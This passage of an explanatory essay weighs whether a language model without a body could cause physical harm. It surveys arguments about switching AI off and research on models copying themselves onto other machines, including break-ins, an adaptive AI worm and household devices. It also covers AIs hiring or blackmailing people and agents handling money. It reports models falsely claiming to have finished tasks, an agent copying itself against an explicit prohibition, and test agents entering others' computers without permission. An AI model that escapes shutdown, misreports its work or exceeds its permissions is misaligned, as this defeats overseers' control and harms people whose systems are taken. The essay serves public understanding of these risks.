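# Does the lack of a physical body limit what a language model could do?

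## Why do people think an AI without a body is harmless?

The embodiment objection is the claim that artificial intelligence poses little danger as long as it has no physical body. Sceptics raised it in the 2010s against philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, who warned of machines far more intelligent than people. People now raise it about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot can give bad advice, but it seems unlikely to cause serious physical harm because it has no hands. Whether this is right depends partly on how the program works and what people connect it to.

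A language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text, and now often images and actions too. It takes in a passage and computes how likely each possible word or part of a word is to come next. Software then picks one of the likely options, adds it to the passage and runs the calculation again. What the model learned in training is stored in a file of numbers called its weights. Anyone with that file and suitable chips can run the model, and copying the file to a second set of chips creates a second working model. On its own, though, a model only turns text into more text.

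A harness is ordinary software that connects a model to the outside world. It passes information to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses. An agent is a model that works in a loop with a harness until the task is complete, using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account.

Suppose someone asks an agent to have a bag of potting soil delivered to her flat. The harness adds to her request a list of the commands it can carry out (search, open a page, fill in a form, pay) and passes the whole text to the model. The model outputs a line such as "search: potting soil, 10 litres". The harness scans each output for lines in this format, so it runs the search, adds the results to the text and passes the longer text back. The next output names a page to open, and the one after that a button to press. After a dozen rounds, the model has output a few hundred words,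 the harness has sent off an order form with the user's card details, and the shop's computer has accepted it. People do the rest, and they have no reason to ask who placed the order. In 2023 a reader of Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, pointed out that staff in an Amazon warehouse take items off shelves and pack them at the direction of software. A driver then brings the bag to the door.

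### Four claims in one objection

Few serious sceptics would deny that a program can order potting soil. They doubt something larger, and the phrase "it has no body" covers at least four different doubts:

1. Software cannot act on the physical world.
2. People can always switch it off.
3. It cannot understand the world without bodily experience.
4. It depends on people to maintain its hardware.

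In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his site Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski doubted that an AI could do much without a body. Stephen Hawking was one of the most brilliant people alive, he said, but could do nothing if his cat did not want to go into its carrier. An AI would at first be "sitting on a server somewhere, lacking agency in the world", and would have to talk to people to get what it wanted. But an AI that can talk to people could ask them to act for it, as Hawking could have asked somebody to pick up the cat.

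In his 2023 essay on why he does not fear an AI takeover, Lee argued that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would begin with none of them. That argument doesn't address how much an AI could acquire later. The remedy Lee proposed in Understanding AI is to avoid putting AI in control of weapons and other key infrastructure, which would be pointless if software could never act on the physical world.

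Some prominent people think AI is unlikely to be a threat because humans could turn it off. *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, a 2017 Scientific American article by Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, includes some of their arguments. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, asked whether humans wouldn't notice a takeover and turn the computers off. Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering in Bristol, called the risk improbable, though not impossible, because it depends on a series of events: people build an AI equal to a human, the AI comes to understand its own workings, improves itself into something superintelligent and starts to consume resources, and people then fail to pull the plug. According to Philosophy Talk's *Should You Fear AI?*, the software engineer Grady Booch also argued in a TED talk that we can always unplug what we have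 built.

Unplugging an AI works only if somebody notices the trouble in time, is willing to act, and can reach every running copy. The security specialist Bruce Schneier is optimistic about noticing. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), on his blog Schneier on Security, he worries about AI and robotics because they affect the world directly and physically, but he expects people to see new risks long before they arrive. Willingness is less certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, give an example in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that when OpenAI turned off the ChatGPT-4o model, users demanded its return in large numbers, although the model had done nothing to organise them. Whether anyone can reach every copy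 depends on where the model's weights are. Once copies run on machines in several countries, no single switch stops them all, and researchers have begun to test whether models can make such copies without help.

The strong version of the claim about bodily experience is that nothing can understand what "slippery" means without having slipped, a dispute that bears most directly on robots. Lee has defended a more practical version since a 2014 article for Vox, which Electronic Design summarised in *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014). He argued that a brilliant English speaker locked in a room with stacks of books about the Chinese language would never become fluent, because fluency comes from dealing with Chinese speakers, and that most of the information needed to solve hard problems "isn't written down anywhere". Language models have since learned to produce fluent Chinese,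 largely from written text, which weakens his example, though his point about unwritten knowledge holds up better.

Lee returned to the question in late 2023, in an exchange with readers of Understanding AI. He granted that a million AIs running at a hundred times human speed could design a rocket much faster than a team of engineers could, but said somebody would still have to build and test it. One reader answered that a test is only a shortcut for people who lack the computing power to simulate. Lee disagreed, because every simulation simplifies and only a physical test shows whether the simplifications were the right ones. A supplier might also deliver a part that does not match its specification. The reader pointed out that engineers do not develop skyscrapers by watching prototypes collapse. Both have a point. Builders can get a skyscraper right the first time because they have more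 than a century of experience to draw on, much of it in print, where a model can read it. There is less experience to draw on for a new kind of rocket. The reader's best argument was that a hostile system could still run tests, as long as it needed few enough of them, and could do them quickly enough, to stay ahead of the people trying to stop it.

Lee also made the claim about maintenance. He wrote in 2014 that machines depend on people for energy, raw materials and repair, and that robots able to build, fix and supply every other machine would be so complex that they would need more robots to service them. Evolution avoided this regress by starting with the cell, a fairly simple unit that copies itself, and robots have nothing like it. By 2023 he had more concrete examples of work that few if any robots had the dexterity to do, such as fixing overhead power lines or underground fibre cables,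 driving delivery trucks and replacing failing servers. Lee and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argued over this again in 2026.

Dependence on human repair crews is a serious obstacle to machines carrying on after people are gone, but it gives much less protection against smaller harms. An embezzler depends on the bank that employs him and still steals from it. An AI system that needs the staff of a power station has every reason to leave them alone, but it could still harm other people.

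### The remote-worker reply

The standard reply compares an AI system with a person who works from home. Set out as an argument, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person with only a computer and an internet connection can cause almost any physical event that people can cause, by paying others, persuading them, or operating equipment from a distance.
2. A capable enough language model with a suitable harness can do whatever such a person can do.
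3. So a language model does not need a body to cause almost any physical event that people can cause.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. In a comment on Lee's 2023 essay, a reader put the argument to him more simply. Many people earn a living without ever appearing in person, and they can use the money to hire others to do things in cities they will never visit. A government could forbid AI systems to spend money, but economic pressure would work against the ban, and an AI that broke into someone's email could still use blackmail.

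Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI with internet access can do anything a remote worker or a hacker could do from a computer. It can get people to act for it by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them, much as some crime bosses have run their empires from prison. The two add that early language models have already brought groups of people together in one place, in one case by accident. An AI might also act through robots, since software seems to limit today's robots more than hardware does, and AI companies might well put their own systems in charge of a fleet. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would need robots, because a couple of human assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough.

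Jailed crime bosses show that people can keep their influence while physically confined, but they are a weaker guide to how an AI would begin, because a boss already has lieutenants, money and a reputation for violence, all acquired in person. Lee stressed this difference in his late-2023 replies in Understanding AI. He argued that people are most open to persuasion by those they trust, that talking face to face works better than a phone call and a call works better than text, and that an AI "starts off with no friends". His ranking of these ways of communicating was a general judgement about persuasion that experiments can test. His point about friends does not apply to paying people for work, because a contractor who is paid on time rarely asks to meet the client.

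Holden Karnofsky replied to this view in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He asks the reader to imagine a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as large as Earth's and growing fast, who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that anyone who would worry about them should also worry about a large set of AIs without bodies.

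The size of that population is based on Cotra's estimate of the computing power a human-level system would need. Karnofsky supposes that such a system appears around 2036 and can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. Training it takes roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations and running one copy takes about 10^14 per second, so the computing used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or some 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky puts the number at "several hundred million", which is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then increase their number by earning money to rent more hardware or by finding ways to run on less of it.

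Karnofsky argues that AIs could be dangerous without superintelligence if there were enough copies, each with the skills of a well-paid scientist, programmer or trader. He admits that people's ability to unplug servers would make things harder for the AIs, but he thinks a large population of them would find people to rent property and machines on its behalf.

### How far the reply holds

Karnofsky's comparison of AI to humans on another planet is a good answer to the claim that software cannot act on the physical world. It doesn't help answer the objections that an AI lacks bodily experience, needs people to maintain it, or can be switched off, because the imagined humans have none of these weaknesses. They have bodies, so nobody doubts that they know what "slippery" means. They also run their own power stations, and nobody on Earth can switch them off. Karnofsky addresses the off switch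 in a separate argument.

His scenario also assumes the AI is skilled, since he defines it as a system that can do a remote worker's job. A real model fits that definition only if it has each of the abilities the job requires. The psychologist Steven Pinker has long objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can attain any goal. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, he describes it as a set of gadgets, each with knowledge of how to pursue particular goals in particular domains. If he is right, a model that programs well may still be bad at managing a hired courier. But the reply still holds if a model has only some of these skills. A model that can do half of what a remote worker does can still cause many physical events, and paying a courier is among the easier things remote workers do.

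Computing costs may also limit the number of copies. At 2021 prices, about a dollar for 10^17 operations, a training run of 10^30 operations would cost ten trillion dollars, a tenth of the world's annual output at the time. Before anyone makes such a run, computing has to become far cheaper or training has to need far less of it. The supply of chips and electricity could also slow progress. A physicist's blog post, Nanoscale Views' *artificial intelligence extrapolation* (June 2024), responded to another forecast of very fast progress by objecting that nobody can simply declare that vastly more generating capacity will exist in three years, when gigawatt power plants alone take years to site and build. The post also notes that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that more efficient hardware is physically possible. These limits matter for Karnofsky's population of AIs but hardly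 at all for the ordinary case of one agent hiring one person, which takes only one copy.

Large numbers would help the AIs only if they worked together. Karnofsky starts by asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people consistently design AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. Critics reply that many companies and governments will have AI, so a balance of power will keep any one system in check. He answers that this balance is no help if all the systems are on the same side. That is true, but it leaves open whether they would be. Lee expects a pluralistic and competitive economy with many AI systems, and one of his readers at Understanding AI added that any AI trying to win people over would have to compete with other AIs under human direction. Hundreds of millions of copies of one model might coordinate more easily than that many people do, because the copies share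 weights. But sharing weights does not by itself give them a shared aim when different customers have set them different tasks.

Lee's sharpest criticism concerns the premise about remote workers. He could not accept Karnofsky's idea that AIs would develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. In Understanding AI, he imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and asked what it would do next. He argued that a large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would realise that they were building killer robots, and some of them would tell the government. A remote island would need ports and airports before it could have factories, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make small arms, but a global war requires heavy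 equipment. He acknowledged that a superintelligence might think of something he could not.

Lee's argument is a good one about armies. Remote workers can cause almost any single physical event, but it does not follow that they can cause a great many of them, unnoticed, over several years. But Karnofsky's list of methods also includes hacking computer systems until most of the other side's equipment stops working, and developing biological weapons. Neither requires a robot factory, though Lee's doubts about unwritten knowledge and physical tests would apply to the laboratory work. Lee's argument also doesn't cover harm well short of conquest. When a reader described AI systems that rerouted traffic and sent swarms of toy drones to gullible customers, the reply in the thread was that it is hard to see how this leads to taking over the world. That is true, but those drones could still injure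 people, and the question of whether software can do serious physical harm has to include cases of that size.

Karnofsky's scenario has also been criticized for leaving out geopolitics. It skips to about 2036, when a single developer has the first human-level system, and barely covers what states would do before then. The United States and China already compete over chips, raw materials and AI research, and each might come to see the other's lead as a threat to its existence. A government would then probably fund and direct the training run, and copies of the system might work on drones, mining or surveillance before they did any commercial science. A rival might attack the project, or rush out its own system within a year or two and take less care over safety. Hundreds of millions of copies would also need job descriptions and supervision, and whatever they designed would still have to go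 through factories, trials and regulators.

These complications make the scenario less predictable, but not obviously safer. A state that feared attack might harden its research sites against missiles, give them their own power supply, and staff them with people cut off from the outside world. Karnofsky's AIs need property and servers that outsiders cannot easily shut down, and such a site would come close.

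Even if both premises hold, the conclusion concerns only what a model could do. Karnofsky acknowledges this and leaves the question of why AIs would attack anyone to later posts. He starts with capability because, he argues, very few things could end civilisation if they "tried", so anyone about to build one should have to explain why it would not be dangerous. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* treats the claim that advanced systems would have bad goals and the claim that they would be capable of taking control as separate steps in the wider argument. The remote-worker reply addresses only the second. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun doubt the claim about goals. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), they argue that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse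 to dominate others.

Someone can accept the whole remote-worker reply and still agree with Zador and LeCun. But their argument isn't reassuring when a person has the bad intention. One of Lee's readers thought that felons with better tools were "the real story", and an agent doesn't need a motive of its own to carry out a task a felon gives it.

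## Can a language model copy itself and stay running?

Whether people could always switch an AI off depends partly on whether it can copy itself and keep the copies running. A model self-replicates when it makes a working copy of its weights and harness on another computer without human help. Moving the file is the easy part, since any agent with a command line can issue a copy command. The model then has to run the copy on suitable chips, and the copy keeps running only while the machine has power and nobody deletes it.

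### Four things a model would have to do

The most useful breakdown of the problem comes from the UK government body that tests AI systems. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) is a set of tests for four abilities that a model would need:

1. Obtaining resources: getting the money or the computers to run new copies.
2. Obtaining weights: getting its own weights out of the place where the developer keeps them.
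3. Installing a copy: setting itself up on new computers.
4. Staying running: keeping its access to those computers, and keeping out of human control, for long periods.

The institute found these four by adapting fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to trace an accident back to the events that would have to happen first. It divided them into 20 families of tasks, with 86 tasks in all according to its diagram but 65 according to the accompanying text. In one family, the model must sign up for an account with a cloud computing company, including passing simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it must install copies of itself across a network, and the institute checks whether a copy can then do the same.

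The institute argues that a model that fails some of the four tasks probably cannot replicate, even if it can do the others. For example, a model that steals its own weights still needs a chip to run them on.

Passing a separate test of each part does not show that a model could complete all four in sequence, and the institute does not claim that it does. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each part, independently of the others, it will complete all four about 66 per cent of the time. If it has a 50 per cent chance at each, it will complete all four about 6 per cent of the time, and a real attempt would have far more than four steps. Separate tests also start from a clean setup prepared by the researchers, while in a real attempt each part starts from whatever the last one left behind. A model might earn money in a form that no cloud company accepts, or rent a machine that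 is too small for its weights.

The institute's scoring was generous too. It gave credit if a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, so a model with a one-in-fifteen chance on each attempt would pass about half the time. The best of the seven models it tested in 2025 scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 on the hardest versions. Models did well at using the websites of computing providers and at sending cryptocurrency. All of them failed an identity check that asked for a selfie and a matching identity card. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running, and to get weights past realistic defences. Some failures had causes other than a lack of ability. Some models claimed to have finished tasks they had never begun, and others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to go on.

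A model that fails one of these tasks can sometimes get what it needs another way, though. An identity check stops a model from renting a computer, but not from taking over somebody else's. A model also doesn't need to steal its weights if its developer has published them.

Models' scores on the institute's tests of self-replication rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, according to a summary in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). A score of 60 per cent on test tasks does not mean that a model has a 60 per cent chance of escaping. The institute also reported that no model spontaneously tried to replicate in its evaluations.

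### What the Fudan researchers supplied

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether models could install a complete copy of themselves, rather than testing each step separately. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), they connected 32 models to the same kind of harness and gave each ten trials. Eleven models produced a working copy at least once. The best two, one from the French company Mistral and one from Alibaba's Qwen series, succeeded in seven of their ten trials. A Qwen model small enough to run on a good personal computer, with about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), succeeded in three. That figure comes from the paper's results, but its introduction gives a 10 per cent success rate for a model of that size.

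The paper defines self-replication as making a separate, running copy on a device that the system can already access. Having that access made the test much easier. The researchers put the weights in a labelled folder on the starting machine, next to scripts for launching the model. Their instructions to the model included the address and passkey for an access service. When the model used the passkey, the service gave it a second simulated computer with a data-centre chip and the basic software already installed. Both simulated computers ran on the same physical server.

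The model still had to work out what it consisted of and move the right files. The researchers had deliberately left some entries off the list of required software, so it also had to notice what was missing and install it. Then it had to start both the model and the harness, within two hours for the larger models and 40 minutes for the rest. A trial counted as a success if the copy was running and replied to a greeting.

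The experiment gave the models a suitable machine, so it tested whether they could install a copy and provided almost no evidence about the other three parts. Still, the result was news at the time, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models could complete few of the key steps in their own tests. The Fudan team argued that those tests had failed to bring out what the models could do. Its own experiment used models that ranked well below the leading ones, some of them from mid-2024. If models that old could install themselves on a suitable machine, installation will not hold back newer ones for long.

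All of these models had been told to copy themselves. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (September 2025), Zhang, Yu and their team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory looked for copying that nobody had requested. They put 21 agents in charge of simulated online services. In one scenario, traffic rose and the agent had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds, which it could do by starting more copies of itself. The researchers counted how often it started more copies than the job needed.

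Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B made too many copies in all ten trials, starting 66 altogether, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 never made too many and started 20. Both fixed the overloaded service every time, so a test that measured only success would have rated them equal. Across the study, more than half the agents showed a marked tendency to make too many copies. But when the researchers added a conflicting instruction that forbade any use of the cluster's resources, Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet made none.

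These agents already had permission to manage the computers they used and could start a copy with a single routine command. Too many copies would run up a bill and might disrupt other services, but they would all be on the owner's machines, where the owner could shut them down.

### Open and closed weights

Developers release models in two main ways. They publish the weights of open-weight models, such as those in the Qwen series, and anyone can download, run or alter them. With a closed model, such as Claude or GPT-5.4, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and customers send text to those servers and get text back.

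An agent that uses a closed model may have its harness on a customer's laptop, but the model itself runs in a data centre. If the agent copies everything it can find to another machine, it copies only the harness, and the new harness has to call the same data centre. This is why Pan and colleagues tested mainly open models. They point out that if OpenAI turned off its server, the original and its supposed replica would stop together.

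An open-weight model's weights are already available, and it may need very little hardware. Air and colleagues ran a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that cost one or two dollars an hour to rent. A leading closed model would have to get its weights out of a guarded cluster and then find other machines powerful enough to run them. Air and colleagues expect that this may take specialised infrastructure and far more hardware than a small model needs, but add that smaller models and cheaper ways of running them could make it easier.

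A closed model might try to avoid the theft by training a replacement. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tried something similar with one of the smallest pre-trained models, a Qwen with 0.6 billion parameters. The parent model trained a new model on samples of its own output, including the instructions for repeating the process. The child learned those instructions almost perfectly but acquired only part of the parent's knowledge, and the training took billions of pieces of text and days of computing. Hintze concludes that a large model cannot yet reproduce this way, for technical and economic reasons.

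A closed model can install someone else's open model and pass on its instructions. This is easier than copying itself, and the open model can keep running after the closed one stops.

### Palisade's 81 per cent

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether an agent could break into a computer and install a model on it. Earlier studies had tested these two abilities separately. Each run had two simulated computers. The agent started on one, which held a set of weights and a harness, and was instructed to get into the other and set up a working copy there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

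| Model and release date | Weights it copied | Runs it refused | Working copies in the remaining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
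| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Claude Opus 4.6's 81 per cent success rate applies only to the first generation of copies, and those were copies of another model, Qwen3.5-122B. Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights, so the researchers stored the openly available Qwen model on the starting machine for it to install. Qwen is worse at the task. When it had to do the next break-in itself, against a different target, it produced a working copy in only 9 per cent of runs. At the third step, it did so in 6 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse.

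The percentages also exclude runs that the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half of its 82 runs, and with those included, it produced a copy in about 15 per cent. Refusals offer some protection, but they are unreliable, because Air and colleagues found them inconsistent and anyone who has an open model's weights can train it not to refuse.

Palisade's step-by-step counts show that a model can do well at the early steps of copying itself and still usually fail to produce a working copy. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs that it did not refuse, so it would have scored perfectly on a test of break-ins alone. It transferred the weights in 32 of those runs and started the software that serves the model in 26, but only 6 of the resulting copies answered a request.

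Only the Qwen rows show full self-replication, because there the model copied its own weights. In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues set up four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first machine and then left it alone. It broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers ended it when they ran out of targets. One chain shows that self-replication is possible but is little evidence of how often it would work. When the researchers left copies to launch the next attack by themselves in the simulated setting, Qwen3.5-122B got a working copy in 2 runs out of 32.

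Palisade made all the target machines easy to attack. Each had one planted weakness, a suitable chip, enough disk space and none of the defences a company would normally add. The agent's instructions also named the machine to attack. Outside the laboratory, an agent would first have to find such machines, and Air and colleagues think this is probably the main bottleneck. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist who took no part in the study, likened the test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He thought the outcome might look far less frightening on a real company network with even moderate monitoring.

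Even so, the trend in the table is hard to dismiss, because every model faced equally easy targets. Anthropic's models rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months.

### A worm that uses the computers it infects

A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without human help. The WannaCry worm, which disrupted Britain's health service in 2017, used a weakness that its makers had chosen in advance, so owners who had fixed that weakness were safe from it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a prototype that works out a different attack for each machine it targets. The prototype uses an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre chip. It runs on the machines it has taken over, so its makers don't have to pay for its computing.

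The team ran the worm 15 times in an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, for seven days each time. On average it gained full control of 23.1 machines and spread to 20.4 of them, or about 62 per cent of the network. The chain of copies reached about five generations on average and seven at most. A single attempt to take over a machine succeeded only 44 per cent of the time, but many copies were running, so a failed attempt was usually followed by another. The worm also succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts against three machines whose weaknesses became public only after the model's training ended, because the researchers had given it access to published information about those weaknesses.

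It is less clear how much of this was the model copying itself. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with a chip that could run the model. The other 28 received only the harness and sent requests to a model elsewhere, so on average at least 15 of the 20 copies had no weights of their own. The main runs did not test whether the worm could install its model on the other five either. The researchers had 30 chips to share among several networks, so they ran the model for every copy on a common pool. They tested installation separately on machines with real chips, where it worked in 68.8 per cent of 32 attempts.

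People had also written the tools that did most of the installing. The model often made errors setting up software without them, and with them it succeeded on 88 per cent of the machines it had taken over. This help matters in judging whether a model could escape on its own initiative, but much less in judging whether a criminal could use one, since a criminal could write the tools too.

The network was unusually easy to attack, because every machine had at least one planted weakness and none ran antivirus or other active defences. Guan and colleagues say the results show how well the agent can reason about weaknesses, not whether it could find a few vulnerable machines among many well-protected ones. They nevertheless call a self-replicating AI adversary "a present capability". That fairly describes what ran in their laboratory, but whether it would spread through a defended network is still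 unknown.

### Televisions and ovens

All these experiments needed data-centre chips, which few computers on the internet have. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study Anthropic published on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman argue that small models may be months away from copying themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. The copies would spread slowly, doubling in number over days, but would be hard to shut down because there is no central place to do it.

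A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do all of them in a row. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reported that GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests from which the researchers had removed some security steps.

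According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics said that the experiments were too simple, that the controlling model ran somewhere else, and that the study therefore did not show self-replication. The second criticism is the most damaging, because the models small enough for cheap devices could not complete the sequence and only a larger one did. volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report on the study, says even a model with 26 billion parameters was too big for one television box, so the researchers had to spread it over 15. Preparing the devices to run a model took 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model and 71 to 150 for the larger. The full sequence worked only on simulated devices, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not shown a model spreading among real ones.

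Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on the simplified tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. A small model that passed those tests would still have to deal with real devices and the security steps that the researchers took out.

According to the Czech report, Anthropic estimated that a network the size of Kimwolf, an existing criminal network of hijacked devices, could hold about 133,000 copies of a model. If the number of copies doubled every three days and nobody removed any, one copy would grow to roughly that many in 51 days. But the whole network would have at most the computing power of 40 Nvidia H100 chips, so more than 3,000 copies would have to share the equivalent of each chip. Anyone could rent 40 H100s for $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues quote. Karnofsky imagined several hundred million copies, each doing the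 work of a skilled professional, and a network of hijacked television boxes would fall far short of that. It would, however, give its operator a system that nobody could turn off all at once.

Such copies could still improve, because agents can write down what they have learned for later copies to use. According to the Czech report, the small model's success at setting up devices in Anthropic's tests rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent when each generation left notes for the next. The copies would not improve through natural selection, as living things do, because Hintze points out that copying a file of weights is exact and so produces no variation to select from.

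### Staying running

There is much less evidence on whether copies could survive once people started looking for them. Palisade ended its chain after less than three hours. The Toronto worm ran for a week, but nobody was trying to remove it.

A group of copies can outlast any one of them, and it grows as long as each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody finds it. In Palisade's tests, a replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If a copy made one attempt an hour and succeeded 6 per cent of the time, as Qwen3.5-122B did when it launched its own next step, it would need about 17 hours, on average, to make one new copy. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder, which at that rate is long enough for about 14 new copies.

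This calculation is generous to the model, because it assumes that every copy finds a new, badly defended machine with a suitable chip every hour. The ten days may also be generous, because human intruders often try to stay quiet and a large language model is hard to move quietly. The files for Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and O'Reilly compared sending that much data through a company's network after every break-in to walking through a china shop swinging a ball and chain. Hintze also expects that people would easily detect a current large model spreading covertly, though better hardware and algorithms may change that. Smaller models are easier to hide but have so far been worse at replicating, except for Qwen3.6-27B, which did better than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B.

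In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to other organisations' computers without permission, according to ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests* and a later account by Anthropic. These incidents do not show agents copying themselves.

An unauthorised copy may be safest inside an AI company. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that such copying could be more likely in a setting already built to run powerful models, according to an Albanian summary, *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*. A closed model there would have suitable chips and software nearby, and it might not have to move its weights past the company's outer defences. But the company has more reason than most to check what its machines are running, and it can turn them off.

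Developers now treat replication as a less important warning sign than they once did. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's early safety policy listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI has moved it to a research category, where it cannot delay a release. Both companies made these changes while scores on replication tests were rising.

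Every copy depends on electricity and repairs that people provide, and a copy on a stolen machine also depends on the owner not noticing. Renting a machine would remove the risk of being noticed by its owner, since a hosting company has little reason to cut off a paying customer. But the model would need money and often proof of identity to rent one.

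## Can a language model earn and spend money on its own?

With money, a model could rent computers instead of breaking into them, pay couriers and technicians, and order equipment. Much of the remote-worker reply depends on the model being able to pay for these things.

Customers already pay a great deal for what language models produce, but the money goes to AI companies, whose managers decide how to spend it. To act independently, a model would have to receive and hold money itself, and spend it without a person approving each step.

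### Accounts, wallets and payment systems

Most agents that spend money use an account that belongs to a person or a company. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses, opened a shop called Andon Market in April 2026. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), the founders signed a three-year lease, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave the debit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude. Luna could then order stock, but the company was still the bank's customer and could cancel the card at any time.

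A cryptocurrency wallet does not need a bank. Anyone who has its key, a secret number, can sign an instruction to move the coins. The computers that keep the shared record of payments check the signature, not who or what produced it, so a harness can hold a key as easily as a person can. Models were already good at sending cryptocurrency in the AI Security Institute's replication tests. But few landlords or hardware suppliers accept cryptocurrency. Exchanges that turn it into ordinary money generally have to check who their customers are, and the companies that issue the main dollar-linked coins can freeze those coins.

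Since 2025, technology companies have also built payment systems for agents. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the user signs a digital mandate that sets out what the agent may buy and on what terms. The shop and the card company can then check that a person authorised each order. Coinbase's x402, released a few months earlier, handles small payments between machines and doesn't require a link to a person, only a wallet with money in it. A website replies to a request with a price, the agent's software sends that amount in a dollar-linked coin, and the site delivers the data or service without anyone having to open an account.

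### Who owns the money

No major legal system treats software as a person, so a model cannot own property, sign a lease in its own name or sue a supplier who cheats it. It can still make purchases on someone else's behalf. Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 template for state laws under which programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. The contract binds the person or company using the program, so if an agent orders potting soil, its user owes the shop the price.

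Andon Market needed people for most of its legal business. A wholly owned subsidiary of Andon Labs owns the shop, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Andon Labs also formally employs the staff and helped with permits, as Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reported. Opening the bank account also required a human, because American banks must identify at least one individual who controls a company before opening its first account.

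The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law might allow software to control a limited liability company that has no human members left. Other scholars dispute his reading. Even if he is right, a person would have to set up the company, and a bank would still ask for a person's name.

These rules restrict an agent less than they seem to. An agent could spend money it does not legally own, as a thief can. Lack of legal standing would mainly hurt an unsupervised agent in long-term dealings such as leases and loans, where it might need a court to enforce the agreement. It would matter much less in a single purchase paid for in advance. A human owner who is careless or approves of what the agent is doing also satisfies the legal requirements without restraining the agent.

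### Claude as a shopkeeper

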